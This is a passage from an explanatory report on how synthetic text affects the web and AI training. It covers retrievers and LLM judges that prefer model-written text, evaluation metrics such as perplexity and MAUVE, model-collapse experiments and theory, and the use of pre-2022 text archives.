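| Contriever | 24.0% | 31.0% | 25.9% | 32.5% |

All four neural retrievers favoured the rewrites. When ANCE put a relevant abstract first, it was the rewrite 62 percent of the time. BM25 tended to favour human text in this test, but showed no preference at the top of the ranking when ChatGPT had rewritten the abstracts.

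Many search systems add a second stage, in which a slower model re-sorts the best results from the first. Adding this stage made the preference for rewrites stronger. One such model, monoT5, re-sorted BM25's top 100 results and put a relevant rewrite first for 39.7 percent of queries and a relevant original first for 19.7 percent.

The rewrites don't seem to have been better answers. The researchers and their colleagues compared 50 pairs from each collection without knowing which text was the rewrite, and found the two equally relevant in 99 of the 100 pairs. The rankers also did about equally well when the team searched the originals and the rewrites separately, so the rewrites had an advantage only when both were searched together.

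### Low perplexity as a suspected cause

Many neural retrievers are built on BERT, an older language model that learned to fill in missing words. Text from newer models is usually more predictable to BERT than human text is. In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue that retrievers wrongly score text as more relevant when it is more predictable.

In the first experiment, Llama 2 rewrote passages at different temperatures, which changed how predictable the text was but hardly changed its content. On three collections, the retrieval model ANCE gave higher relevance scores on average as average perplexity fell, meaning the text became more predictable, with correlations stronger than −0.8. But averages hide the differences between individual passages, so these correlations don't show that perplexity has much influence on any one passage's score.

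The team then estimated the size of the effect with a two-stage regression. The first stage predicts a passage's perplexity from whether a person or a model wrote it, and the second predicts the relevance score from that predicted perplexity. With only two kinds of author, this amounts to a division:

effect of perplexity = (average score of rewrites − average score of originals) / (average perplexity of rewrites − average perplexity of originals)

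If the rewrites score 0.6 points higher and their perplexity is 3 units lower, the estimated effect is −0.2 points per unit of perplexity. This calculation assumes that rewriting changes the score only by changing the perplexity. If rewrites also score higher because they are shorter or use more specific words, the estimate wrongly includes that gain in the effect of perplexity.

The estimate was negative and statistically significant in 10 of 18 combinations of retriever and collection, and Wang and colleagues call the effect relatively weak.

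Two studies from 2026 cast further doubt on perplexity as the main cause. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, measured perplexity with the retriever's own network and checked how often the more predictable passage of a pair also got the higher relevance score. It did so about half the time, as it would by chance, and only 42.2 percent of the time for Contriever on scientific abstracts. The perplexity measurements may be poor, because they required attaching BERT's original word-prediction layer to a network that had since changed.

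In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) found correlations of only −0.02 to −0.03 between perplexity and relevance scores across 57.6 million query-passage pairs. Such a weak influence could still decide the order of two passages with the same meaning, but perplexity is unlikely to fully explain why retrievers prefer LLM-generated text.

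### Retrievers that prefer human text

The retrievers in the first study had something else in common, which was that all of them had trained on MS MARCO. This is a large collection of search queries with passages labelled as relevant to them. Xion and Nejdl reproduced the original result and then tested retrievers that had not yet had this training. The table shows what happened to Contriever. The figures are the difference between the human and the model result as a percentage of their average, so a positive figure means a preference for human text:

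| Contriever's training | Abstracts | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled text only | +19.9 | +17.7 |
| Plus MS MARCO | −25.5 | −22.6 |
| Plus human passages from the same collection | −16.5 | +96.4 |
| Plus model rewrites of those passages | −57.1 | −49.7 |

Before it was trained on labelled queries, Contriever tended to rank human text above synthetic text. Training on MS MARCO reversed this tendency, and training on human-written Wikipedia passages made the original tendency much stronger.

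Xion and Nejdl conclude that training on MS MARCO consistently pushes rankings towards model text, but their results are mixed. After training, model rewrites had the advantage in seven of eight combinations of retriever and collection. In three of the eight, however, the preference for rewrites had been stronger before training, and in one of those three it changed to a slight preference for human text.

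The last row of the table matters most for a mixed web. Developers who train a ranker on recent pages will include some synthetic pages among the examples of good results, and the ranker may learn to favour such pages. The experiment used only rewrites as examples, so a collection that is one quarter synthetic should have a smaller effect.

Huang and colleagues tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections. The five trained mainly on relevance labels favoured model text on every collection, although some differences were not statistically significant. The other eight gave mixed results. BCE, a general-purpose model, favoured human text on 12 of the 14 collections, and SimCSE, trained without labels, did so on 13.

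The team attributes this bias to the labels in MS MARCO, where passages labelled as relevant are more predictable than the rest of the collection and use slightly rarer words. Model rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways. A retriever is trained to score the labelled passages above others, so it can learn to score such text higher in general, as well as to match passages to queries. People wrote the MS MARCO passages years before ChatGPT, so a clean human reference doesn't prevent this bias.

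To test the explanation, Huang and colleagues changed the passages that a retriever learns to score low. When they used passages labelled as relevant to other queries, the passages it learned to score high and low had similar styles, and its preference for model text nearly disappeared. On a scale from −1 (only model text in the top five results) to 1 (only human text), the preference averaged −0.023, compared with −0.097 under the usual training method. But the retriever also became worse at finding relevant passages.

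None of this shows how much synthetic text gains in a commercial search engine, which also uses links, clicks and spam filters. Most web pages also have no rewritten version to compete with. Graphite suspects that synthetic articles do poorly in search.

### Models that choose between two descriptions

People also ask chatbots to choose for them. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, collected human descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five language models write alternatives. The same five models then chose between a human and a model-written description of each item. The team showed every pair in both orders, because many models tend to pick whichever option comes first. Thirteen research assistants made the same kind of choice, six for each type of item, without knowing who had written what:

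| Item and author of the alternative | Models chose the model's text | People chose the model's text |
|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Papers, GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Films, GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Products, GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers, GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films, GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The gap is very large for products, moderate for papers, and absent for films when GPT-3.5 wrote the summaries. Six people per type are too few to establish what readers in general prefer. They could also say they had no preference, whereas the models were told to choose. The models in the study are now old, so current ones may choose differently.

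Showing a model each pair in both orders doesn't stop it from choosing by position. If a model takes the first option for 40 percent of the pairs and chooses the model-written text for 90 percent of the rest, it will choose the model-written text 74 percent of the time overall. Some models may therefore prefer model-written text more strongly than the table suggests.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) used the same data to test whether chatbots prefer their own writing. It compared how often models chose their own text with how often they chose other models' text, after adjusting for how attractive each writer's text was and for each judge's general preference for model text. The difference was 1.9 percentage points and could easily be due to chance. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77 and 95 percent of the time, so they seem to share a preference.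 Żatuchin runs a company that measures how chatbots describe brands and has an interest in the answer, but the analysis uses public data.

If each model favoured only its own text, a developer could avoid the bias by using another company's model as the judge. But if models share the same preferences, a panel of five could agree with one another and still differ from human readers.

### A preference or a correct judgment

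An automated judge that usually picks model-written text may be biased, or the text may be better. Laurito and colleagues treat human choices as a rough upper limit on the difference in quality. If a model's description of a lawn mower were more useful, people should prefer it too. This assumption is reasonable for advertisements, but less so for a technical answer that few people can evaluate.

The comparison also requires the two texts to contain the same information. For products, the models wrote from a list of facts extracted from the human description. For films, they had only a title and a year, so a summary could differ from the human one in content as well as style. The product result is therefore better evidence than the film result of a preference for model prose. The comparison would also be less useful if human raters used chatbots to form their opinions.

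On tasks with right and wrong answers, researchers can check whether a model's preference for its own answers is deserved. Żatuchin reviews several studies of models that judge their own answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that most of strong judges' preference for their own answers on such tasks was justified, because the answers were correct. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared judges with reliable reference judgments and rewrote both answers in the same style. The rewriting reduced the judges' preference for their own work by a third to a half, so style accounted for part of it.

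*Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers told three models who had written each source document and asked them to cite the sources for their answers. The models could lean towards documents labelled as human. A judge that prefers model prose when it sees only the text might thus still favour human authorship when it sees a label.

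### Measuring distance from human text

Some tests compare a model's writing directly with a human sample, without a judge. *MAUVE* (2021) introduced a widely known one. It uses a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, groups similar texts into clusters, and compares how the human and model texts are distributed over the clusters.

Let P be the human distribution and Q the model's. MAUVE mixes the two in many proportions, and for each mixture R it calculates how far P and Q are from it. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

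KL(P‖R) = Σ P(i) × ln[P(i) / R(i)]

The sum runs over the clusters, and KL(Q‖R) is calculated the same way. One distance grows when the model rarely writes kinds of text that people write, and the other grows when the model writes kinds of text that people rarely write. Rescaling the two distances and plotting them for all the mixtures gives a curve. The score is the area under this curve, which is close to 0 for very different distributions and 1 for identical ones.

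Held-out perplexity, a simpler measure, is a model's perplexity on texts that its developers kept out of the training data. Both measures depend on the reference texts, but neither detects whether a person wrote them.

A language with only three words shows what happens when some of the reference is synthetic. Suppose that people choose "shows" 60 percent of the time, "reveals" 30 percent and "underscores" 10 percent, while existing models choose them 20, 30 and 50 percent of the time. If a quarter of the reference is synthetic, the share of "shows" in it is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20, or 50 percent. The other two shares are 30 and 20 percent. The perplexity of a new model on this reference is

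perplexity = exp(−Σ r(w) × ln q(w))

where r(w) is a word's share of the reference and q(w) is the probability the new model gives it. Three new models would get these results:

| New model | Shows / reveals / underscores | Perplexity, clean reference | Perplexity, 25% synthetic reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes exactly like people | 60 / 30 / 10 | 2.45 | 2.94 |
| A quarter of the way to existing models | 50 / 30 / 20 | 2.55 | 2.80 |
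| Halfway to existing models | 40 / 30 / 30 | 2.80 | 2.89 |

Lower scores are better. The model that writes exactly like people scores best against the clean reference but worst against the mixed one, where even the model that uses "underscores" three times as often as people do scores better. MAUVE, applied to these three words instead of clusters, would give the second model a perfect score of 1.

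The example exaggerates the difference between human and model writing, and nobody seems to have measured the effect on a real test collection. Developers can avoid the effect by testing on text from before 2022. But old text is probably in many training corpora, so a model may predict it well from memory. Recent text is less likely to have been in the training data but more likely to have been written by a model.

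### Translations and news articles edited by models

Tests of machine translation compare a program's output with a reference translation. BLEU, a common score, counts how many words and short phrases the two share. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, simulated what would happen if the references came from a chatbot. They used Flores, a test set built from English Wikipedia sentences and their translations. They kept the English sentences and had GPT-4o-mini produce new reference translations in 11 languages.

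Most of the translation programs' scores went up with the new references. In French, a program from Helsinki-NLP had beaten Facebook's NLLB on the original references, but NLLB clearly won on the new ones. Neither program had changed, so NLLB's translations must be more like GPT-4o-mini's.

This was an extreme case, because the team replaced every reference. It is also closer to what would happen if a test's translators secretly used a chatbot than to what would happen if Wikipedia changed. If editors had a chatbot revise the English articles, a new edition of Flores would have different English sentences, but human translators could still write the references. The team estimated from word frequencies that models had affected Wikipedia by only about 1 percent in some subject categories by early 2025.

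The second simulation concerned chatbots that look up information before they answer. The team generated multiple-choice questions from articles on Wikinews, a sister site of Wikipedia, and had models answer more than 1,800 of them using passages retrieved from either the original articles or revised versions. Articles revised by GPT-4o-mini worked about as well as the originals, but those revised by Gemini 1.5 Flash clearly lowered the share of correct answers. Revisions by the newer Gemini 3 did less damage.

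In one article, the French president questioned how Ukraine was supposed to protect the city of Kharkiv. The revision merged his remark with the British position, so a model could pick the United Kingdom when asked which country had raised the question. The team wrote the questions from the original articles, which gives the originals some advantage. Still, a rewrite can lose details a reader needs, and a retriever biased toward model-written text might rank it first anyway.

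### Tests that need no human reference

Some tests check an answer without comparing its wording with anyone's writing. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. A programming test runs the code and compares its results with the required ones. Forecasters can compare a weather forecast with the temperature measured the next day. No amount of synthetic text on the web changes whether the proof is valid, the code works or the forecast was right.

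These tests can have other faults. A model may have written the programming tests and left out an important case, or someone may have mistranslated a theorem into formal language, so the checker accepts a proof of the wrong statement. Someone who knows the subject can find such errors without knowing how people wrote before 2022. But no program can prove that a letter of condolence is tactful or that a story is worth reading, so tests of such writing still need human readers.

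## Training models on model output: what the collapse experiments show

A language model trained on today's web learns partly from the output of earlier models, and some of its own output will end up in later crawls. Over several generations, this feedback can lead to model collapse. Experiments reliably produce collapse when each model is trained only on the previous model's output. The damage is much smaller when the original human text stays in the training data, and in theory models can keep improving if enough new human text is added. But no experiment comes close to reproducing the real web, and researchers disagree about what counts as collapse.

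### Wikipedia articles and jackrabbits

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made the problem widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature*. They distinguish early collapse, in which a model begins to lose rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

Their main experiment used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They trained the model further on the real text, then had it write a 64-token continuation for every 64-token block in the collection. The next model learned from these continuations and wrote its own, and so on for nine generations.

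Extra training on the real text lowered the model's perplexity on Wikipedia from 115 to 34. When the team kept none of the original text for later generations, performance fell "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which is hard to reconcile with the starting figure of 34. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, describe perplexity as rising, then falling back and levelling off 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's. Even the later models therefore predicted Wikipedia far better than the model had before the extra training. When the team mixed a random 10 percent of the original data into each generation, performance got only slightly worse.

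Later generations of the model produced more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, along with some that it would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation wrote about black-tailed, white-tailed, blue-tailed and red-tailed jackrabbits. The team suspected that repetition was causing the collapse, so they penalised repeated phrases, but this made later models even worse.

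The team's use of beam search probably sped up the loss of variety. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation, so it avoids rare wording even if the model has learned it perfectly. Most chatbots instead choose words with some randomness.

### Why rare cases disappear first

Suppose a model learns nothing except how often each word occurs. If a word has frequency q, the probability that it is missing from a sample of M words is

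(1 − q)^M

A word with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000 words. If it is absent, a model trained on that sample gives it a frequency of zero, and it cannot appear in later samples. Common words are very unlikely to be lost this way. A larger sample preserves more words, but a large corpus always contains some names and facts that occur only once or twice, and these can still be lost.

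The same thing happens to the spread of a bell curve, or normal distribution. Draw n numbers from one with variance σ², fit a new curve to them, draw n numbers from the new curve, and repeat. The usual method, maximum likelihood, chooses the curve that makes the observed numbers most probable. Its variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean, x̄. If μ is the true mean, then

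Σ(xᵢ − μ)² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² + n(x̄ − μ)²

On average the left side is nσ² and the last term is σ². The middle term therefore averages (n − 1)σ², and dividing by n gives an expected fitted variance of (1 − 1/n)σ². Each generation multiplies the expected variance by the same factor, so after t generations it is

(1 − 1/n)^t × σ²

With 100 numbers per generation, about 37 percent of the original variance remains on average after 100 generations. At that variance, if the curve has stayed centred, values more than two original standard deviations from the mean fall from 4.6 percent of the samples to about 0.1 percent. A few runs with a large variance raise the average, and in a typical run only about 13 percent remains. With a million numbers per generation, an average of 99.99 percent would remain.

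Schaeffer and colleagues make a similar point about the word-frequency example. The number of model generations until only one word is left grows in proportion to the sample size, so with a corpus as large as the web it would take trillions of generations. Rare words would disappear much sooner.

### Replacing old data or keeping it

In both examples, each generation discards the previous generation's data, but on the web, old pages mostly stay online alongside new ones. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore compared models trained only on the newest data with models trained on all the data accumulated so far.

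"Is Model Collapse Inevitable?" (2024) describes experiments with language models of 9 to 125 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size, which either replaced the previous data or was added to it, and the next model trained from scratch on the result. At every model size, error on held-out stories rose with each generation when the data was replaced, but stayed level or fell when it accumulated. Under replacement, generating the stories at a lower sampling temperature made the error rise faster.

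GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written TinyStories, so the "real" data in this experiment was synthetic. The two procedures can still be compared, but the stories lack most of the rare words and unusual styles that people fear losing. In a parallel experiment with pictures of faces, the models that accumulated data did slowly get worse. They still varied major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses.

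The team also proved a result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. Each model labels new data for the next and adds random noise of the same size. With replacement, every generation adds its full share of error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of generations. With accumulation, the data from generation i makes up only 1/i of the training set when it arrives. Its noise shifts the fitted line by 1/i as much, which adds 1/i² to the squared error. The total after n generations is the first model's error multiplied by

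1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. A third procedure discards all earlier data but makes each new synthetic set larger, to match the size of the accumulated data:

| Generation | Data replaced | Replaced by ever larger synthetic sets | All data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The figures are multiples of the first model's error. More data helps, but only the procedure that keeps the original data limits the error. Even with that procedure, the hundredth model's error is 63 percent higher than the first's, although it has a hundred times as much data. In *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024), Dey and Donoho extend the result to a broad class of statistical models.

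Developers rarely train on everything they have. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse or Thrive*, added a procedure in which data accumulates but each model trains on a sample of fixed size. If every generation adds as much text as the original collection held, only a tenth of that sample is original by the tenth generation. They tested three procedures on normal distributions, on another simple statistical method and on the fine-tuning of language models:

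| Procedure | Result |
|---|---|
| Each generation replaces the data | Collapse in every setting |
| Data accumulates, and models train on all of it | Error stays stable |
| Data accumulates, and models train on a fixed-size sample | Error grows slowly |

The third procedure is probably closest to current practice, although developers choose pages by quality instead of at random. All three leave out the new text that people keep writing on the web.

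### What 1 percent of synthetic data can do

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues show in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) that if even 1 percent of the training data is synthetic, adding more data can stop improving the model.

A simple case shows why. Suppose that in the real data y is 2 times x, while in the synthetic data it is 3 times x. If 10 percent of the data is synthetic, a model that fits one line to everything settles on 2.1, and a larger dataset with the same mixture only makes it more certain of 2.1. For a synthetic share p, the error that remains with unlimited data is

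remaining error ≈ p² × mismatch

The mismatch, which is the squared difference between the real and synthetic relationships, is 1 here. A model trained only on real data has no such remainder.

The remaining error is proportional to the square of the synthetic share, p. With 1 percent synthetic data, it is one ten-thousandth of the error from training on synthetic data alone, and with 10 percent it is one hundredth. Developers would notice it only once their models were good enough for errors of that size to matter. The result therefore describes a limit on improvement and gives no reason to expect that a small synthetic share will ruin a model.

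Dohmatob and colleagues find that larger models generally degrade more when the synthetic data is poor, although this can reverse for very large models. Giving synthetic data less weight in training doesn't remove the remaining error unless that weight is close to zero.

Their analysis covers a single round of training, with a mismatch fixed in advance. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' setting, the mismatch comes from the previous model's errors and shrinks as that model improves. They also count any data that differs from the test data as synthetic, so human text from 2010 would have the same effect as model output on a model tested on writing from 2026.

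### When accumulation fails

The proofs that accumulation works cover particular kinds of model. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) asked what a model needs in general for accumulation to work. In their setting, each generation adds n samples to the earlier data, and the next model is fit to all the data by maximum likelihood.

Their positive result is that every generation stays close to the truth, with an error of roughly 1/√n, as long as n grows slightly with the number of generations. The guarantee still holds after 1,000 generations, when only 0.1 percent of the data is real. It requires that the model's probabilities change smoothly with its parameters, that the data contain enough information to determine those parameters, and that every model in the family be able to produce the same set of outputs.

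Barzilai and Shamir then showed that keeping the original data isn't enough by itself, by constructing families of models that break these conditions. All of them learn the truth given enough real data. In one construction, the first model is excellent, but the second has a substantial chance of being bad, even though half of its data is real. In another, collapse eventually happens however many samples each generation has.

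They believe neural networks mostly satisfy the conditions, at least approximately. For example, a language model gives every token some probability, so no text is strictly impossible for it. But nobody has shown that the theorem applies to a large language model trained in the usual way. The constructed families are also mathematical counterexamples that nobody would use to generate text.

### Opposite verdicts on the same result

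Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Three concern the model's error on real data. Any increase in error counts as collapse under the first, but the second requires a catastrophic increase and the third requires growth without limit. Four concern the model's output, which may lose variance, lose or blur whole categories, lose rare cases, or include things that never occur in real data. The eighth is a change in how much a model improves with additional data, which Dohmatob and colleagues found.

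Researchers can therefore disagree while looking at the same graph. Alemohammad and colleagues (2023) trained StyleGAN2, a program that generates faces, on a mixture that included its own pictures. The error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the graph was better evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising. The two definitions also disagree about several other results:

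| Experiment or model | Does the error rise? | Does it grow without limit? |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, synthetic faces added to the data | Yes | No |
| OPT-125m, no original text kept | Yes | No |
| Linear regression, data replaced | Yes | Yes |
| Linear regression, all data kept | Yes | No |
| Normal distribution, variance divided by n | Yes | No |
| Normal distribution, variance divided by n − 1 | Yes | Yes |

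The last two rows differ only in whether the variance estimate divides by n or n − 1. Statisticians often use n − 1 to correct the average shrinkage, as Shumailov and colleagues do in their theorem. The expected variance then stays constant because a few runs with enormous variance offset the rest. In practically every run, the variance still shrinks to nothing. The expected squared distance from the original distribution also grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this growth comes from the mean drifting away, not from the loss of rare cases. With division by n, the mean settles as the variance shrinks, and the expected squared distance never exceeds twice the original variance. By the strictest definition, that process doesn't collapse, although it ends with almost every sample the same.

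The definitions of collapse that concern rare cases and variety are the relevant ones for anyone who wants a model to preserve the range of human writing. A model's average error can stay the same while it loses uncommon names or a minority dialect, because these make up so little of the test text.

Schaeffer and colleagues expect that future models will not suffer a catastrophic or unlimited rise in error, because developers keep old data and improve their filters. They expect models to lose some rare cases, but can't say how many or how fast. Several of them also wrote the papers on accumulation, so they are partly judging their own work. Still, their forecast about average error fits the evidence fairly well, including the FineWeb team's finding that small models trained on crawls from early 2024 did no worse.

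### OLMo-2 trained on its own text

Most of these experiments used tiny models or simple statistics. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, used OLMo-2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, the model generated a billion tokens and then continued its pretraining on them. It wrote either with no prompt or as a continuation of 3 or 64 tokens from its original training corpus. The scores below are averages over six tests of knowledge and reasoning:

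| Model | Average score | Perplexity on the original corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, at the start | 59.9 | 11.0 |
| After three rounds, no prompt | 58.6 | 11.8 |
| After three rounds, 64-token prompts | 59.0 | 12.0 |
| 13 billion parameters, at the start | 65.3 | 9.6 |
| After three rounds, no prompt | 63.6 | 10.2 |
| After three rounds, 64-token prompts | 63.6 | 10.1 |

The decline is small but consistent, and a billion tokens is very little compared with the trillions in the original training. To check whether the extra training itself caused the decline, the team instead continued training on a billion tokens from the developers' corpus for later pretraining. The smaller model's score rose to 60.6, and the larger one's stayed at 65.3.

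Filtering the generated text by perplexity didn't help. The team tried keeping the most predictable, middle or least predictable third, and the best of these only matched the starting score after one round. A measure of variety in the generated text had no consistent relationship with the scores either. The team blames the poor quality of the generated text. GPT-4o rated the original corpus above the smaller model's unprompted text in 86 percent of comparisons in the first round and 98 percent in the third. Automated judges often favour model prose, so these ratings are reasonable evidence that the generated text was bad.

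In *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues introduce collapsebench, a program that runs the whole cycle of generating synthetic data, selecting from it and training on it, so that researchers can compare results. In their tests of repeated continual pretraining, accuracy fell consistently when the synthetic share of the data was high. Selecting the synthetic data in a realistic way reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it.

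These are closer to a commercial language model than OPT-125m is, but they don't represent the web much better. Nobody publishes a billion tokens that a model wrote without a request. People ask for something specific, often discard bad answers and edit good ones, and these choices add information the model didn't have. In some studies, models improved by training on their own text. Nakamura and colleagues explain this the same way, since the researchers designed the prompts and picked out the good answers.

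The web also contains the output of many models. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) studied models that learn from one another and found two effects that an experiment with a single model can't show. Learning from other models can help a model by exposing it to concepts missing from its own training data, but it can also make the models' performance on shared tasks more alike.

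### Whether developers need to know which text is human

Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) argue in *SynthSentry* that strategies that accumulate data as a remedy for collapse "presuppose you can tell [human and synthetic text] apart". If so, accumulation would be of little use on the web, where most pages aren't labelled as either.

But the procedure doesn't need labels; a developer only has to keep the old data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained their models on the whole collection, and Dey and Donoho describe the same method as working "without any discrimination between real and synthetic data".

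Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, go further and ask whether a model can improve by training on an unlabelled mixture. In their simplified language model, which estimates how often each word follows a given context, generation t learns from nₜ samples. A share αₜ of these is new human text, and the previous model wrote the rest. If Rₜ is the expected squared error, then

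Rₜ = (n₀ / nₜ) × R₀ + (1 − 1/nₜ) × (1 − αₜ)² × Rₜ₋₁

The first term is the error from having a limited sample, which shrinks as the sample grows. The second is the error inherited from the previous model, which shrinks as the human share rises. If the sample size and the human share stay constant, the error settles at a fixed multiple of the first model's error:

| Human share of each generation's data | Long-run error, as a multiple of the first model's |
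|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 |
| 76% | 1.06 |
| 50% | 1.33 |
| 25% | 2.29 |
| 10% | 5.26 |

An estimated 24 percent of web pages contained synthetic text in August 2026, which corresponds to a human share of 76 percent. With no new human text, the multiple grows until it equals the number of samples.

If the training sample grows with each generation, the error eventually goes to zero for any constant share of human text. For example, if the data doubles each generation and only 10 percent of it is human, the error first rises by 31 percent but is 14 percent below its starting point by the fifth generation. The error still goes to zero if the human share declines towards zero, as long as the share declines slowly enough and the sample grows fast enough. Without new human text, no method can reliably beat the best use of the original data, because the synthetic text contains no new information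 about how people write.

Labels aren't needed to avoid collapse under these conditions, but they would reduce the error much further. In the doubling example, a developer who had kept the original sample and could identify all the human text in the five generations would have 7.2 times as much human data as at the start. Training on that alone would cut the error to 14 percent of its starting value, compared with 86 percent for the unlabelled mixture.

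A developer without labels also can't tell whether the conditions hold. Bakshi and Chakraborty acknowledge that the human share is hard to estimate. They also acknowledge that their theory assumes human language stays the same, though people may be picking up habits from models. They tested a small GPT-2 model on film plots from Wikipedia. Training on synthetic plots alone made it much worse, while adding new human plots in each round prevented this. The model improved in one of the two runs with new human plots, but the paper is inconsistent about which one. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) studies a similar inflow of new human and synthetic text for a much wider range of distributions and models.

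Filtering a crawl with an imperfect detector can still raise its share of human text. With Open Pangram's measured error rates, a filter would keep 95.5 percent of human pages and 27.5 percent of synthetic ones, so a crawl that is 24 percent synthetic would become about 8 percent synthetic. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos, 2025) proposes this kind of remedy. As models write more like people, their text becomes harder to detect but also less harmful as training data.

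Other proposals select training text regardless of who wrote it. *Beyond Model Collapse* proposes checking the quality of synthetic examples, since recognising a good example is easier than producing one. *Learning by Surprise* (2024) recommends keeping the texts that a model predicts least well, which perplexity filters usually discard. In its experiments, this worked at least as well as training on human data. Nakamura and colleagues found no such benefit from keeping OLMo-2's least predictable text, but all their candidate texts came from the model itself, so the filter had no human text to select.

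SynthSentry is a program that checks a whole collection of text before training. It measures how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly rare phrases thin out, and how much three small language models' predictability scores differ for each text. It then combines these measures into one score for how far the collection is from normal text. If the measures were uncorrelated and differed from normal by 2, 1 and 2 standard deviations, the score would be √(4 + 1 + 4), or 3.

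"Normal" here means a sample of text from before generative models became widespread, so the program needs a clean reference but no labels for the collection it checks. Myakala and colleagues' results also do not show whether such a check improves models. In a small fine-tuning test, synthetic text did not reduce accuracy, so the filter had no loss to repair, and removing more text than was synthetic risked making the model worse.

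### Measuring collapse requires human text

Even if models can be trained without labels, measuring the result requires a clean test set. Every error in Bakshi and Chakraborty's formula is a distance from the true human distribution. Shumailov and colleagues could see their models decline because they kept testing them on the original Wikipedia text.

In the example with 100 numbers per generation, the expected variance falls by only 1 percent each generation. Someone who compared each curve only with samples from the previous one would see almost nothing wrong, even after most of the original variance was gone. A developer who takes test texts from the latest crawl has partly the same problem, because earlier models wrote some of them.

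Measures that use no human text can be badly misleading. As a stress test, *Open CDLM* (2026) simulates a model that always writes the same text, by repeating one carefully chosen text 512 times. Average perplexity fell from 26.0 to 2.5, which would normally suggest much more fluent writing, and a measure of word variety within each text rose slightly. The problem showed only in the MAUVE score, which compares the collection with real text and is close to 1 when the two are alike. It dropped from 0.96 to 0.004.

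Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, found that models trained repeatedly on synthetic text can remain fluent while their factual accuracy declines. A reader who doesn't already know the facts may not notice the errors, because the answers are still confident and well written.

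## Securing human text: old archives, marks on model output and paid writers

Developers who need text of known origin can use archives from before 2022, remove text marked as model output from newer collections, or pay people to write. The archives are huge and cheap, but they become more out of date every year. The filtered collections are recent but still contain an unknown amount of synthetic text. Paid writing is also recent, but many writers use chatbots unless someone monitors them.

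### Text from before 2022

People often compare old archives to steel made before the first nuclear explosions in 1945. Steelmakers blow air or oxygen through molten metal, and after 1945 the air carried traces of radioactive fallout, which ended up in the steel. Builders of sensitive radiation detectors therefore looked for older steel, some of it from sunken warships. In 2023 the programmer John Graham-Cumming set up a website called Low-background Steel, which lists collections from before the spread of generative AI. These collections include a copy of Wikipedia from August 2022, the out-of-copyright books of Project Gutenberg, and the Arctic Code Vault, a snapshot of open-source software from February 2020 that GitHub stored in a former coal mine on Svalbard.

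The comparison between old human text and steel made before nuclear testing is too pessimistic in one respect, because anyone can copy an old text without using it up. It is too optimistic in two others. Fallout declined after most countries stopped testing bombs in the atmosphere, and ordinary new steel is now clean enough for most instruments, but nothing similar removes synthetic text from the web. Old steel also works as well as it ever did, while a text from 2013 is a worse sample of current writing than it was in 2014.

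Researchers still rely on old collections for most of their human examples. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, a detector benchmark from November 2026, takes its news from XSum, a collection of BBC articles published in 2018, and its academic writing from computer science papers of 2020 and 2021. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 produced the synthetic versions, so the human and synthetic texts differ in age by several years, and a detector trained on them could partly learn that difference.

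*Who Writes What* (2025) uses older human text, 5,138 essays from a 2013 collection of English writing by learners in Asia. Each of the 2,569 learners wrote one essay about part-time jobs and one about banning smoking in restaurants, and twelve recent models then wrote on the same two questions. The collection records each learner's sex, field of study and level of English, which few web archives do. But the smoking essays may be dated, because Japan, where some of the learners live, has restricted smoking in restaurants by law since 2020, and a student answering today might well write about vaping.

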